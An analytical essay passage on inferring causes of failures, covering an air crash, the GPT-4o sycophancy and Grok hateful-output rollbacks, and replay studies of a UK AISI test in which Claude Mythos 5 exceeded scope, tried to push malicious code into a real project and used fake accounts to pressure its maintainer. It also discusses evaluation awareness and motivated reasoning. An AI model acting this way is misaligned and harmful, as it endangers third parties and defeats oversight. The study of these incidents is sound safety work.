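The analysts distinguished hard tasks from easy ones reasonably well, though many underestimated the difficulty of the hardest. Their probability estimates were much less reliable. Teams' estimates for the same task could differ by a factor of ten or more. Even teams using the same method rated the factors differently, as the Cape Town raters did with drug reactions.

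Fourteen crews are also too few to check a small error rate. Even if none of the 14 failed, the true rate could be as high as 19%, so the study could not distinguish SPAR-H's 2% from 0.2% or 10%. The study provides some support for using performance-shaping factors to decide which conditions deserve attention, but very little for using them to calculate the probability that fatigue caused a particular crash.

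### Hindsight

Anyone who reads the cockpit transcript today already knows that the flight crashed. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those people rated the outcome as more predictable than people who had not been told it did, even when he asked them to judge as if they did not know. This hindsight bias makes the first officer's warning sound decisive, although captains hear many warnings on flights that end safely.

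Investigators can answer part of this objection. The crew's hours of sleep do not depend on how the flight ended, and neither does the fact that the first officer spoke up before the final turn. The objection applies more strongly to the interpretation of the captain's response, because the NASA specialists knew about both the crash and the sleepless night when they found signs of fatigue in the transcript. Crash investigators could blind their experts, as the National Halothane Study did, by giving them transcripts from tired and rested crews, and from safe and unsafe landings, and testing whether they can pick out the tired crews.

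### Tired crews who landed safely

The crew's fatigue may have been coincidental to the crash, just as a birth defect may be coincidental to the mother's use of Bendectin. The airline's chief executive told investigators that to stay competitive, the company had to "work everything right to the edge" of the rules, and that this was common in the industry, so many other crews may have been just as tired. If 30% of freight crews were this tired on a given afternoon, about 30% of afternoon crashes would involve such a crew even if fatigue did no harm. Investigators need to know how many equally tired crews landed without trouble to find out whether fatigue did harm, but nobody counted them.

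The Board's own study shows how useful such a count can be. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the 37 accidents, but captains fly only about half of all flights, because pilots usually take turns. This comparison with ordinary flights implies that an accident of this kind is more than four times as likely when the captain is flying as when the first officer is, and the captain was flying at Guantánamo. The Board drew no conclusion from this figure alone, and captains may simply take the controls for the difficult landings.

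Pilotfriend's *Pilot Fatigue* quotes the study's finding that crews awake for longer than the median made more errors, and significantly more procedural and tactical ones. That fits the captain's failure to give up the approach. But half the first officers in the study had been awake for no more than 11 hours, so "longer than the median" could mean a normal working day. For tiredness, the study could also compare only crews who had crashed or come close, so it can show that tired crews made more mistakes on the way to an accident, but not how much fatigue raised their chance of having one.

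Investigators also can't get the missing figure by adding up their own findings. Rudin-Brown notes in slides on Canadian railways that, of the 1,200 to 1,400 occurrences reported each year, the safety board fully investigates about 1%. The cases it investigates are unlikely to be typical, since investigators choose those that seem most serious or instructive.

### Finding what one looks for

Investigators are also less likely to blame fatigue if they don't take it seriously. In February 1985 a China Airlines 747 rolled over and dived six miles towards the Pacific after an engine lost power and the crew relied on the autopilot for too long. The captain had crossed five time zones five days earlier and had flown several more trips since. According to the Los Angeles Times' *6 Miles Up and Sleepy*, the NTSB noted this but did not blame fatigue. Aviation Week's *NTSB and Fatigue in Aircraft Accidents*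 reports that a senior official later admitted that investigators had a resistant "mindset" before the Guantánamo crash.

The Board has since been more willing to cite fatigue, though not always as the main cause. Flight Safety Foundation describes a later cargo crash in which both pilots had complained of being tired. The Board said the probable cause was that they continued an unstable approach without monitoring their altitude. It listed fatigue as one of four contributing factors, whereas at Guantánamo it had put fatigue first. It is hard to say what difference in the evidence justified the change in wording.

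*A Method for Applying Fatigue Science to Accident Investigation* (2015) says that estimates of how many accidents involve fatigue vary in large part because people investigate and record accidents differently.

With a written test, a sceptical investigator has to ask about sleep, and an enthusiastic one can't blame fatigue merely because a pilot had a short night. Investigators must still judge performance themselves, so two competent people could disagree about a case like this one.

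### Several conditions instead of one root cause

Flight Safety Australia attributes the captain's bad decisions to fatigue, "plain and simple", but the Board listed several factors besides the captain's errors: the rules on working hours, the events that had lengthened the crew's day, poor training in teamwork, poor guidance on unusual airports, and the Navy's failure to make sure that the controller knew about the strobe.

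Many investigators prefer a list of this kind to a single root cause, partly because several conditions often pass the counterfactual test. The crash probably would not have happened if the captain had been rested, but it also would not have happened if he had stuck with runway 28, and might not have if the strobe had been working. As with the man who smoked and worked with asbestos, blaming one condition does not reduce another's share of the blame.

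Another reason is that each condition suggests its own remedy. The crew's schedule was legal. On a flight within the United States, the airline could schedule a crew for up to 16 hours on duty and 8 hours of flying in 24 hours. The flight to Guantánamo counted as international, so the limits were 24 hours on duty and 12 hours of flying. No limit applied to the empty flight home that the airline had planned for the same crew. The NTSB asked the regulator to count empty flights towards the limits and to bring the limits into line with research on sleep.

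The Board's other recommendations would have helped even rested crews. The military's contract representative had a briefing form with a photograph of runway 10 and instructions for the approach, but did not give it to the captain because he believed the captain had been there before. The regulations let pilots fly to difficult airports without special preparation if the weather was good, and the Board wanted to end that exemption.

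An investigator who stopped at either the captain's fatigue or the rules that allowed it might have missed other conditions on the list, such as the strobe. But the list doesn't rank the conditions, and investigators of almost any crash could find a few training courses that should have been better. They still have to ask whether the crash would have been less likely without each condition.

Some remedies do not depend on whether fatigue caused the crash. In January 1994, four months before the Board's letter, the military banned its civilian contractors from using runway 10.

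## Faults in GPT-4o and Grok that ended when an update was undone

A company that runs a chatbot can withdraw an update within a day or so and see whether the fault goes away, much as doctors stop a drug to see whether the patient improves. The NTSB could not run a similar test by sending a rested crew back to fly the same approach. In 2025 OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both withdrew updates after public failures and published accounts of what had gone wrong. xAI blamed three sentences in Grok's instructions, while OpenAI could confidently blame only the release as a whole.

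### Four days of flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

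Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update had mostly done well in tests before launch. Users liked it in an A/B test, which compares people given a new version with people who aren't. Those given the update were also more likely to come back daily, according to employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

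If OpenAI assigned users at random, as is usual, the A/B test was a randomised trial of the update, but it measured the wrong outcome. Raters could have scored the stored conversations for flattery afterwards, without knowing which version had written each reply. Those scores would have been better evidence than any rollback, but OpenAI's account does not include any.

### What the rollback could and could not show

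OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model handled memory, among other things.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account, on 2 May, said more cautiously that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they might have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that memory had made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more simply that staff identified the heavy weight on exchanges users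 liked as the cause. User feedback is the main suspected cause in all three accounts, but OpenAI published no figures for any of the changes.

The system prompt was another suspected cause. Interconnects (2025) notes that the release changed both the prompt and the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin as saying the launch prompt "had unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's longer account mentions the prompt only as part of the fix.

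For some hours between Sunday night and the end of the rollback, people were using the new weights with the edited prompt. If OpenAI had measured flattery during those hours, it would have learned how much the prompt edit helped. Even a large improvement would not have proved that the launch prompt caused the flattery, because a new instruction can suppress behavior that came from training. Similarly, Ms. A's antipsychotic could have relieved her psychosis whatever its cause.

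The rollback was also an incomplete test, because it removed only the latest update. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, but the restored version, from late March, still included the earlier ones.

GPT-4o had hundreds of millions of users, so a fall in its rate of flattery could hardly be due to chance, as one patient's recovery might be. But users knew about the rollback, so their impressions of the restored version were not blinded. According to The Decoder (2025), free users got the old version back before paying users did. OpenAI could have partly addressed the lack of blinding by checking whether flattery fell among free users while it stayed high among paying users.

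### Why undoing a bundle cannot identify the part that mattered

Suppose an update contains two changes, A and B, and the share of flattering replies rises from 2% to 20%. Here is what three explanations predict for each combination:

| Explanation | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is responsible | 2% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| A and B act only together | 2% | 2% | 2% | 20% |
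| Either is enough | 2% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A rollback compares only the "both" and "neither" columns. Each has the same entry in every row, so a rollback can't distinguish the rows. If the two changes cause the fault only together, adding each one separately to the old version would make both look harmless. Removing each one separately from the new version would also make both look harmless if either change is enough to cause the fault.

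OpenAI suspected that its changes had combined to cause the problem. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but this is poor evidence for that suspicion, because the company was not testing for sycophancy and could have missed some flattery added by each change.

A factorial test tries the changes in every combination. Each change can be present or absent, so k changes need up to 2^k versions. Feedback, memory and fresher data would need 8 versions, and adding the system prompt would make it 16. Changing the prompt only requires editing text, but each combination of training changes needs its own training run. OpenAI may already have had some of these combinations, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many candidates for the April update, each with a slightly different recipe. Scoring those candidates for flattery would have been a partial factorial test.

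OpenAI's published evidence supports the claim that something in the April release made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic than the March version. It is reasonable to suspect the thumbs-up signal, since people often reward agreement, but the rollback did not test that hypothesis.

### Three sentences out of eleven lines

Grok is a chatbot that replies when people tag it in posts on the social network X. In a thread on 12 July 2025, xAI said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally added eleven lines of old instructions to the bot. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed undesired responses that morning and switched the bot off at 3.13 p.m. It later deleted the eleven lines.

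To find which lines were responsible, xAI said that it "conducted multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes part of a system to see what changes. xAI did not say whether it had removed the lines one at a time or in groups. It blamed three of them, which told Grok:

- not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post, and reflect them in its reply
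- to reply like a human and be engaging, without repeating what the post had already said.

xAI said these lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values and to reinforce hateful views already in a thread. It did not blame the line telling Grok to be extremely sceptical of mainstream authority and media.

The thread gives the wording of all eleven lines and the times of the main events. It omits the failure rates, the number of runs, the test conversations, and whether one of the three lines was enough or all three had to be present. Testing every combination of the eleven lines once would take 2^11 = 2,048 runs, which is manageable for a chatbot. Each line would be present in 1,024 runs and absent from the other 1,024. If lines matter only individually or in pairs, 67 combinations would be enough: one with no lines, 11 with a single line and 55 with two.

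The best public evidence for xAI's general explanation is that the fault seems to have occurred only on X. xAI said no other service was affected, and *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger thezvi, relays reports that the private version of Grok behaved normally. If both versions used the same model, something in the public bot's instructions, or in the posts it was reading, must have contributed.

### Trouble before the update

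*‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* (Ha, 2025) appeared on 6 July, the day before the update, so the eleven lines xAI blamed cannot have caused the replies the article describes. The lines may have caused the much worse replies on 8 July.

Other changes may also have caused the earlier replies. PolitiFact reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. eWeek reports several prompt updates between Sunday and Tuesday. A commentator quoted by thezvi also pointed to the removal of warnings about trusting posts on X, and thought Musk's remarks implied that xAI had been retraining the model.

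Prompt edits can shift Grok's opinions. The Decoder describes New York Times tests in which updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July, though this shift was much less extreme than praising Hitler. After the incident, Grok's revised prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. That instruction alone was therefore probably not enough to produce the worst posts, unless xAI's other fixes were masking its effect.

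TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) reports a different objection from the historian Angus Johnston. In one of the most widely shared exchanges, Grok introduced antisemitism with no bigoted posts before it, and persisted while several users objected. An instruction to reflect the tone of a thread cannot explain that exchange, but the line about offending people might. His objection therefore counts more against the claim that users manipulated Grok than against xAI's whole list.

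### What else changed

Several other things changed between the first offensive posts and the bot's return:

- Users' requests. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI said it switched the bot off because of increasing abuse. As word spread, more people probably tried to provoke it. The number of hateful replies would then have risen even if the rate per request had stayed the same.
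- The visible record. Users shared the most shocking replies, and xAI deleted some of them. Sharing made the fault look more common, and deletion made it look rarer.
- Filtering. On 9 July, CBS News reports, xAI said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts. A filter can hide a fault that is still present.
- The software. xAI said it had restructured the entire system, and it released a new model, Grok 4, the day after the posts.
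- Search results. Grok 4 could find the "MechaHitler" jokes when it searched for information about itself. By 15 July, as Willison records, xAI had told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. The first failure had altered the conditions for later tests, like a drug whose effects carry over into the next period of a trial.

Because of these changes, Grok's better behaviour after its return is weak evidence that the eleven lines caused the fault. The ablations could be much stronger evidence if xAI held everything else constant while running them.

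### Putting the lines back

xAI also said that it had simulated the threads that triggered the bad replies, to confirm that the problem was gone. Clean results would mean little without a comparison, because xAI had chosen those threads for having gone wrong. Suppose there were 50 of them, and each had only a 2% chance of producing a hateful reply. All 50 would come out clean 36% of the time (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36) even with the old instructions still in place.

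The evidence would have been more convincing if xAI had put the three lines back into a private copy of the bot and run it on conversations that staff had not used to pick out the suspect lines. With eleven lines to test, a harmless one could easily appear harmful by chance, as Bendectin may have for a few of the 58 defects in the Californian study.

Each conversation would need to be run many times with and without the three lines, using the same model and search results and with the new filter turned off. Graders should not know which version produced each reply. The ratio of the two failure rates would be the relative risk for the three lines, which xAI's account does not include.

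Giving a patient halothane again may injure them, but xAI could have restored the update and tested Grok without posting any replies. OpenAI could have compared the March and April versions of GPT-4o on the same held-out conversations, though this would have implicated only the release as a whole, not a particular change within it.

Judging by xAI's published evidence, something specific to the public bot probably made its posts much worse on 8 July, and the eleven added lines are the most likely cause. xAI may well have identified the right three lines, but outsiders have only the company's word for it.

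### Two investigations with figures

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why users of its programming tool complained of worse results in March and April 2026. Anthropic had reduced the model's default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of replies. These changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic reversed them on 7, 10 and 20 April, which gave it three separate dechallenges.

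Weeks of testing before release had found no harm from the length limit. Anthropic later removed prompt lines to measure their effects, using a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop for two versions of the model. Anthropic gave no margin of error and did not say how many tests it had run, so chance is hard to rule out, although the same drop in both versions makes it somewhat less likely. Removing a prompt line can reveal a harm only if the tests measure that harm, and the earlier tests had missed this one.

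OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a sillier fault with better data. Its models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore far more frequent with that personality than without it:

(66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78 times

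OpenAI then compared training outputs with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

Mentions of goblins and gremlins fell when OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. They rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, because OpenAI had started training that model before finding the cause. Retiring the personality removed an instruction but left many examples containing these creatures in GPT-5.5's training data. OpenAI has since removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. It made both changes, so if a later model mentions goblins less often, it will be unclear which one worked.

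## Replaying Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project

xAI did not publish how often Grok failed with and without the suspect lines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did publish figures of this kind after one of its own tests went wrong.

In July 2026 UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to its *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the limits of the test and acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to the company's model Claude Mythos 5, which AISI had used in 43 of the 122. The tenth was among the 79 runs with other models. In the worst case, Mythos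 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

In some runs, AISI's instructions wrongly implied that there was no permitted way to solve the task. That may have led the model to look for other ways, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the limits in runs where they had the information they needed.

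In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the test's designers had invented them. It may have attacked only because it took them for part of the exercise. If so, evidence that they were real should have stopped it.

### Resuming the run from an edited summary

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this explanation for AISI with replays, which are new runs from a recorded point in the incident. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary and the model continues from that. By editing the summary, the researchers could change what the model knew:

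1. They took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code.
2. They replaced misleading words with neutral ones, such as "personas" with "people".
3. They made up to 16 further edits. Each suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the model was on the real internet. One, for example, noted that the attack would affect real people.
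4. They gave the edited summary to the model and let it continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system invented a realistic result for every action, so nothing the model did reached the internet.
5. In separate runs from the same summaries, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

They let Mythos 5 continue 25 times with none of the further edits, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16, choosing at random which edits to include.

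The researchers could come much closer to observing the counterfactual than doctors can, because they could restore the same state as often as they liked and change only the summary. Nothing carried over from one replay to the next, so any reliable difference in how often the model attacked must have come from the edits. But the researchers removed the word "personas" from every summary, so they could not measure how much it had contributed in July.

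### Different answers, same conduct

With all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, so there was no sign that the edits made it attack less often. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as low as 89%, so the edits might still stop about one run in ten. They might also have made the model more hesitant, which the researchers would have missed because they counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

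The model's answers to direct questions did change. After an average of about four edits, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. Given the same summary, it would usually call the attack harmful if the researchers asked, but continue the attack if they let it work.

The researchers then added a section to the model's summary telling it not to attack the maintainer and to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays. That is worrying after an explicit prohibition, although such an instruction would normally come from the user or the system prompt, and the model might be more likely to obey it there. The fall from 25 to 3 is far too large to be chance, so the model had not been ignoring edits to its summary.

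At this late point in the run, a prohibition had a large effect on whether Mythos 5 attacked, but learning that the maintainer was real had little or no effect. This is strong evidence against the idea that the model would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real.

It is weaker evidence that Mythos 5 knew it was harming someone as it attacked, since a question can make a model consider something it would otherwise have overlooked. In these replays, between 11% and 57% of attacks included any explicit reasoning about harm, depending on the model. The wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear in three.

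The summary may also have encouraged the attack. Even after the edits, it ended with a ranked list of next steps, most of which continued the attack. The model therefore received both facts that counted against attacking and a plan to attack, apparently its own. A model that tends to follow any plan it is given would behave the same way. Deleting the plan but keeping the facts would test this explanation.

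### Before the attack and in the middle of it

Anthropic ran its own replays of the same incident. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports the results:

| Where the replay started | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | None | Began the attack in 83% |
| Early in the run | Model's reasoning notes that its actions might harm real people | Began the attack in 13% |
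| Middle or late in the attack | None | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| Middle or late in the attack | Transcript shows that the developers are real | Stopped by itself in 5% |

The late replays agree with AISI's, which also began with the attack under way. The early ones suggest that the attack was avoidable. If the missing thought about harm is the exposure, the relative risk is 83/13, or about 6.4, and the formula (RR − 1)/RR gives

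(83 − 13)/83 ≈ 84%

So if the replays resemble the original run, the probability is at least 84% that Mythos 5 would not have begun its July attack had its early reasoning included that thought. This probability applies to one particular run and is based on replays of it, whereas for a smoker with lung cancer, investigators had to rely on what happened to other people.

Anthropic wrote the thought into the model's reasoning, so the calculation does not show that Mythos 5 would have had that thought if given the facts. Anthropic also warns that its replays may not match the original environment, partly because a Claude model made up the results of Mythos 5's actions.

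Anthropic suggests that an attack gathers "momentum" once it has begun, but that describes the pattern without explaining it. The comparison also mixes timing with the kind of edit, because the early edit changed the model's own reasoning while the late one changed the evidence available to it. Anthropic would need to try both edits at both points, as in a factorial test, to separate the two effects.

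### A hundred simulated challenges

Replays of one incident cannot show how widespread the behaviour is. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore used an automated system to write 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and named a permitted target. The researchers ran every challenge two to five times with each of eight models, and counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

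| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The behaviour occurs in more than one transcript and in more than one company's models. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

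GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in these challenges, but it often continued Mythos 5's half-finished attack when the researchers gave it the summary. Some of that difference arises because preparation counted as continuing in the replays. But the difference also fits the idea that a model will pursue an inherited plan that it would not have started itself.

The low rates of the newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, seem to result from better training, but evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could also explain them. A model may behave well only because it recognises a test of its conduct, in which case the test will understate how often it would attack in real use. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often.

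One can ask how strong this effect would have to be, as Cornfield did with Fisher's hidden gene. Suppose Mythos 5.1 is just as inclined to attack as Mythos 5, but holds back whenever it recognises a test. To bring the rate down from 60% to 0.3%, it would have to recognise the test in

(60 − 0.3)/60 ≈ 99.5%

of the runs in which it would otherwise have attacked. That is a lot, but it isn't impossible. The same system wrote all 100 challenges, so a feature that gave one away could have given away nearly all of them. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, although the question may have put the idea in its head.

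When they held back, the newer Claude models mostly gave as their reason that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Better values could explain this difference, but so could the newer models suspecting that they were being tested.

GPT-6 Astra's figure of 32%, by contrast, could be too high. In 89% of runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. A model may attack more readily when it treats its victims as fictional than it would on the real internet.

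AISI and Anthropic differ most clearly on why the newer Claude models had lower rates. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI says it cannot rule out evaluation awareness. Both causes could be at work, but AISI's data don't show how much each contributed.

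The newer models did worse in Anthropic's other tests than in the replays. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library of code. In a simulated version of that incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The measured rate for Mythos 5.1 is about 0.3% in one set of simulations and 30% in another, and we can't tell from either how often it would attack real people.

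### Motivated reasoning

AISI judged that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its conclusions about the maintainer depended on what would let it finish the task as well as on the evidence. To test this, Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was invented. But many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is about as likely to be there if the maintainer is real as if he is not (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Other arguments were circular. Mythos 5 reasoned that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a fair contest would never require an attack on one, which assumes that the contest required the attack.

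Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. All of the arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 replays with all 16 edits. As the attack went on, its answers described the maintainer as simulated more often, although the evidence for this had not grown stronger. Another model, Opus 5, rated the new results as evidence against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of the replays, and as evidence for a link in only one.

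A simpler explanation is that Mythos 5 tends to take its surroundings for a simulation whether or not this helps it. The maintainer was real, so the only mistake it could make about whether he was real was to think he was simulated. The researchers also knew the right answer when they drew up their list, and may have been quicker to notice bad arguments for the wrong one. A better test is to present the same evidence when nothing depends on the conclusion. Anthropic did something like this for the uploading incident, by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself. The copies were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the task. This supports AISI's diagnosis, but motive may not explain the whole difference, because the copies did not see the original prompt, which had told the model that it had no internet access.

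Motivated reasoning can't explain every attack either, because in many replays the models attacked without considering the harm. Disregard for the consequences fits those runs better. In its September assessment, Anthropic calls these two faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

AISI also hypothesises that the motivated reasoning came from training that rewards a model for finishing tasks. Such training may favour reasoning that reaches convenient conclusions, because a model whose reasoning rules out a promising route earns less reward. The researchers call their evidence for this "relatively indirect", and say they would need more information about the training to be more confident. Replaying Mythos 5 cannot provide that confidence, because every replay uses the same trained model, which leaves no unexposed condition for comparison. Newer models were trained differently, but they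 also differ from Mythos 5 in many other ways.

Anthropic could examine the training itself but did not find a definitive root cause. It found biased reasoning in records of reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which suggests that this training was not directly encouraging it. This is evidence against AISI's hypothesis but does not refute it, because the biased reasoning could have come from an earlier stage. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. This shows that the exercises help, but it does not identify the cause. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in how strongly they are rewarded for finishing tasks, then replay the July run with each.

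## Asking people and models why they failed

AISI's researchers replayed Mythos 5's run and also questioned the model, but its answers often contradicted its behavior. Accident investigators face a similar problem when they interview a surviving pilot. The pilot may know things that no instrument recorded, but may also be wrong about why he acted as he did.

### Helping a witness remember

In the 1980s the American psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed the cognitive interview to help police get more from witnesses. It goes roughly like this:

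1. The interviewer puts the witness at ease, asks him to do most of the talking and tells him not to guess.
2. The witness pictures the scene again, including where he was, what he could hear and how he felt. People remember more when their surroundings or state of mind resemble those of the original event.
3. He tells the whole story without interruption, including details that seem trivial.
4. The interviewer returns to each part with open questions and avoids suggesting answers.
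5. The witness tells the story in a different order, often backwards, or describes what someone else there could have seen. This makes it harder to fill gaps with what usually happens.

In 55 comparisons involving nearly 2,500 people, witnesses recalled more correct details in a cognitive interview than in an ordinary one. The gain was 0.87 standard deviations, which would put the average witness in a cognitive interview ahead of about 81% of those in an ordinary one. Incorrect details also increased, by 0.28 standard deviations. The share of details that were correct was almost the same, at 85% in cognitive interviews and 82% in ordinary ones.

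Errors increase too, apparently because witnesses lower their threshold for reporting and mention things they are less sure of (Horry, 2020). The investigator gets more to check, and should expect about one detail in seven to be wrong.

The critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed partly by interviewing fire commanders, concentrates on choices. The interviewer and the witness go over one incident several times:

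1. The witness tells the story.
2. Together they draw up a timeline and mark the points where he could have acted differently.
3. At each point, the interviewer asks what he saw, knew, expected and was trying to achieve.
4. The interviewer asks what-if questions, such as whether he would have acted differently without a particular warning.

A witness can report what he saw, knew and intended, though he may misremember it. He usually has to infer why he acted as he did, and his answer to a what-if question is always an inference, because he can't remember something that never happened. The Guantánamo captain could report that he had felt lethargic, but he could only infer whether he would have climbed away if he had slept.

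### Identical stockings and a swinging cord

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people can be badly wrong about what influenced them. In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

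Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some of them a decoy, twirling a weight on a cord, that he had found did not help people solve the problem. All of these people said the decoy had helped them and the swinging cord had not.

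In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then named a detergent and answered similar questions. The pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The pairs therefore contributed to at least half of those answers, by the formula (RR − 1)/RR. The students almost never mentioned the pairs, and instead said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

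The researchers could detect the error only across the group, not in any particular student, because students might have given up to half of those answers without seeing the word pairs. A student who named her mother's detergent may have been right about herself.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own behavior by judging what could plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would. Their best evidence is an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, in which women read about a job applicant. The researchers varied five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and then estimated how much each fact had influenced their ratings. Other people, who had not read the application, guessed how such facts would influence their own ratings.

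For ratings of intelligence, the women's estimates correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, and the onlookers' guesses at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the women's correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14, and the onlookers did about as well. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose counting a correct report as self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an onlooker's guess.

Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of the job-applicant experiment found clear evidence that the women had access to what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some people might have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish.

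*Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts their pessimism with the view of the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who considered verbal reports a rich source of data when combined with other evidence. Ericsson and Simon trusted what people say while thinking aloud more than explanations given afterwards.

### Four ways to question a model

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which resembles thinking aloud. Investigators can also ask for an explanation afterwards, in several ways:

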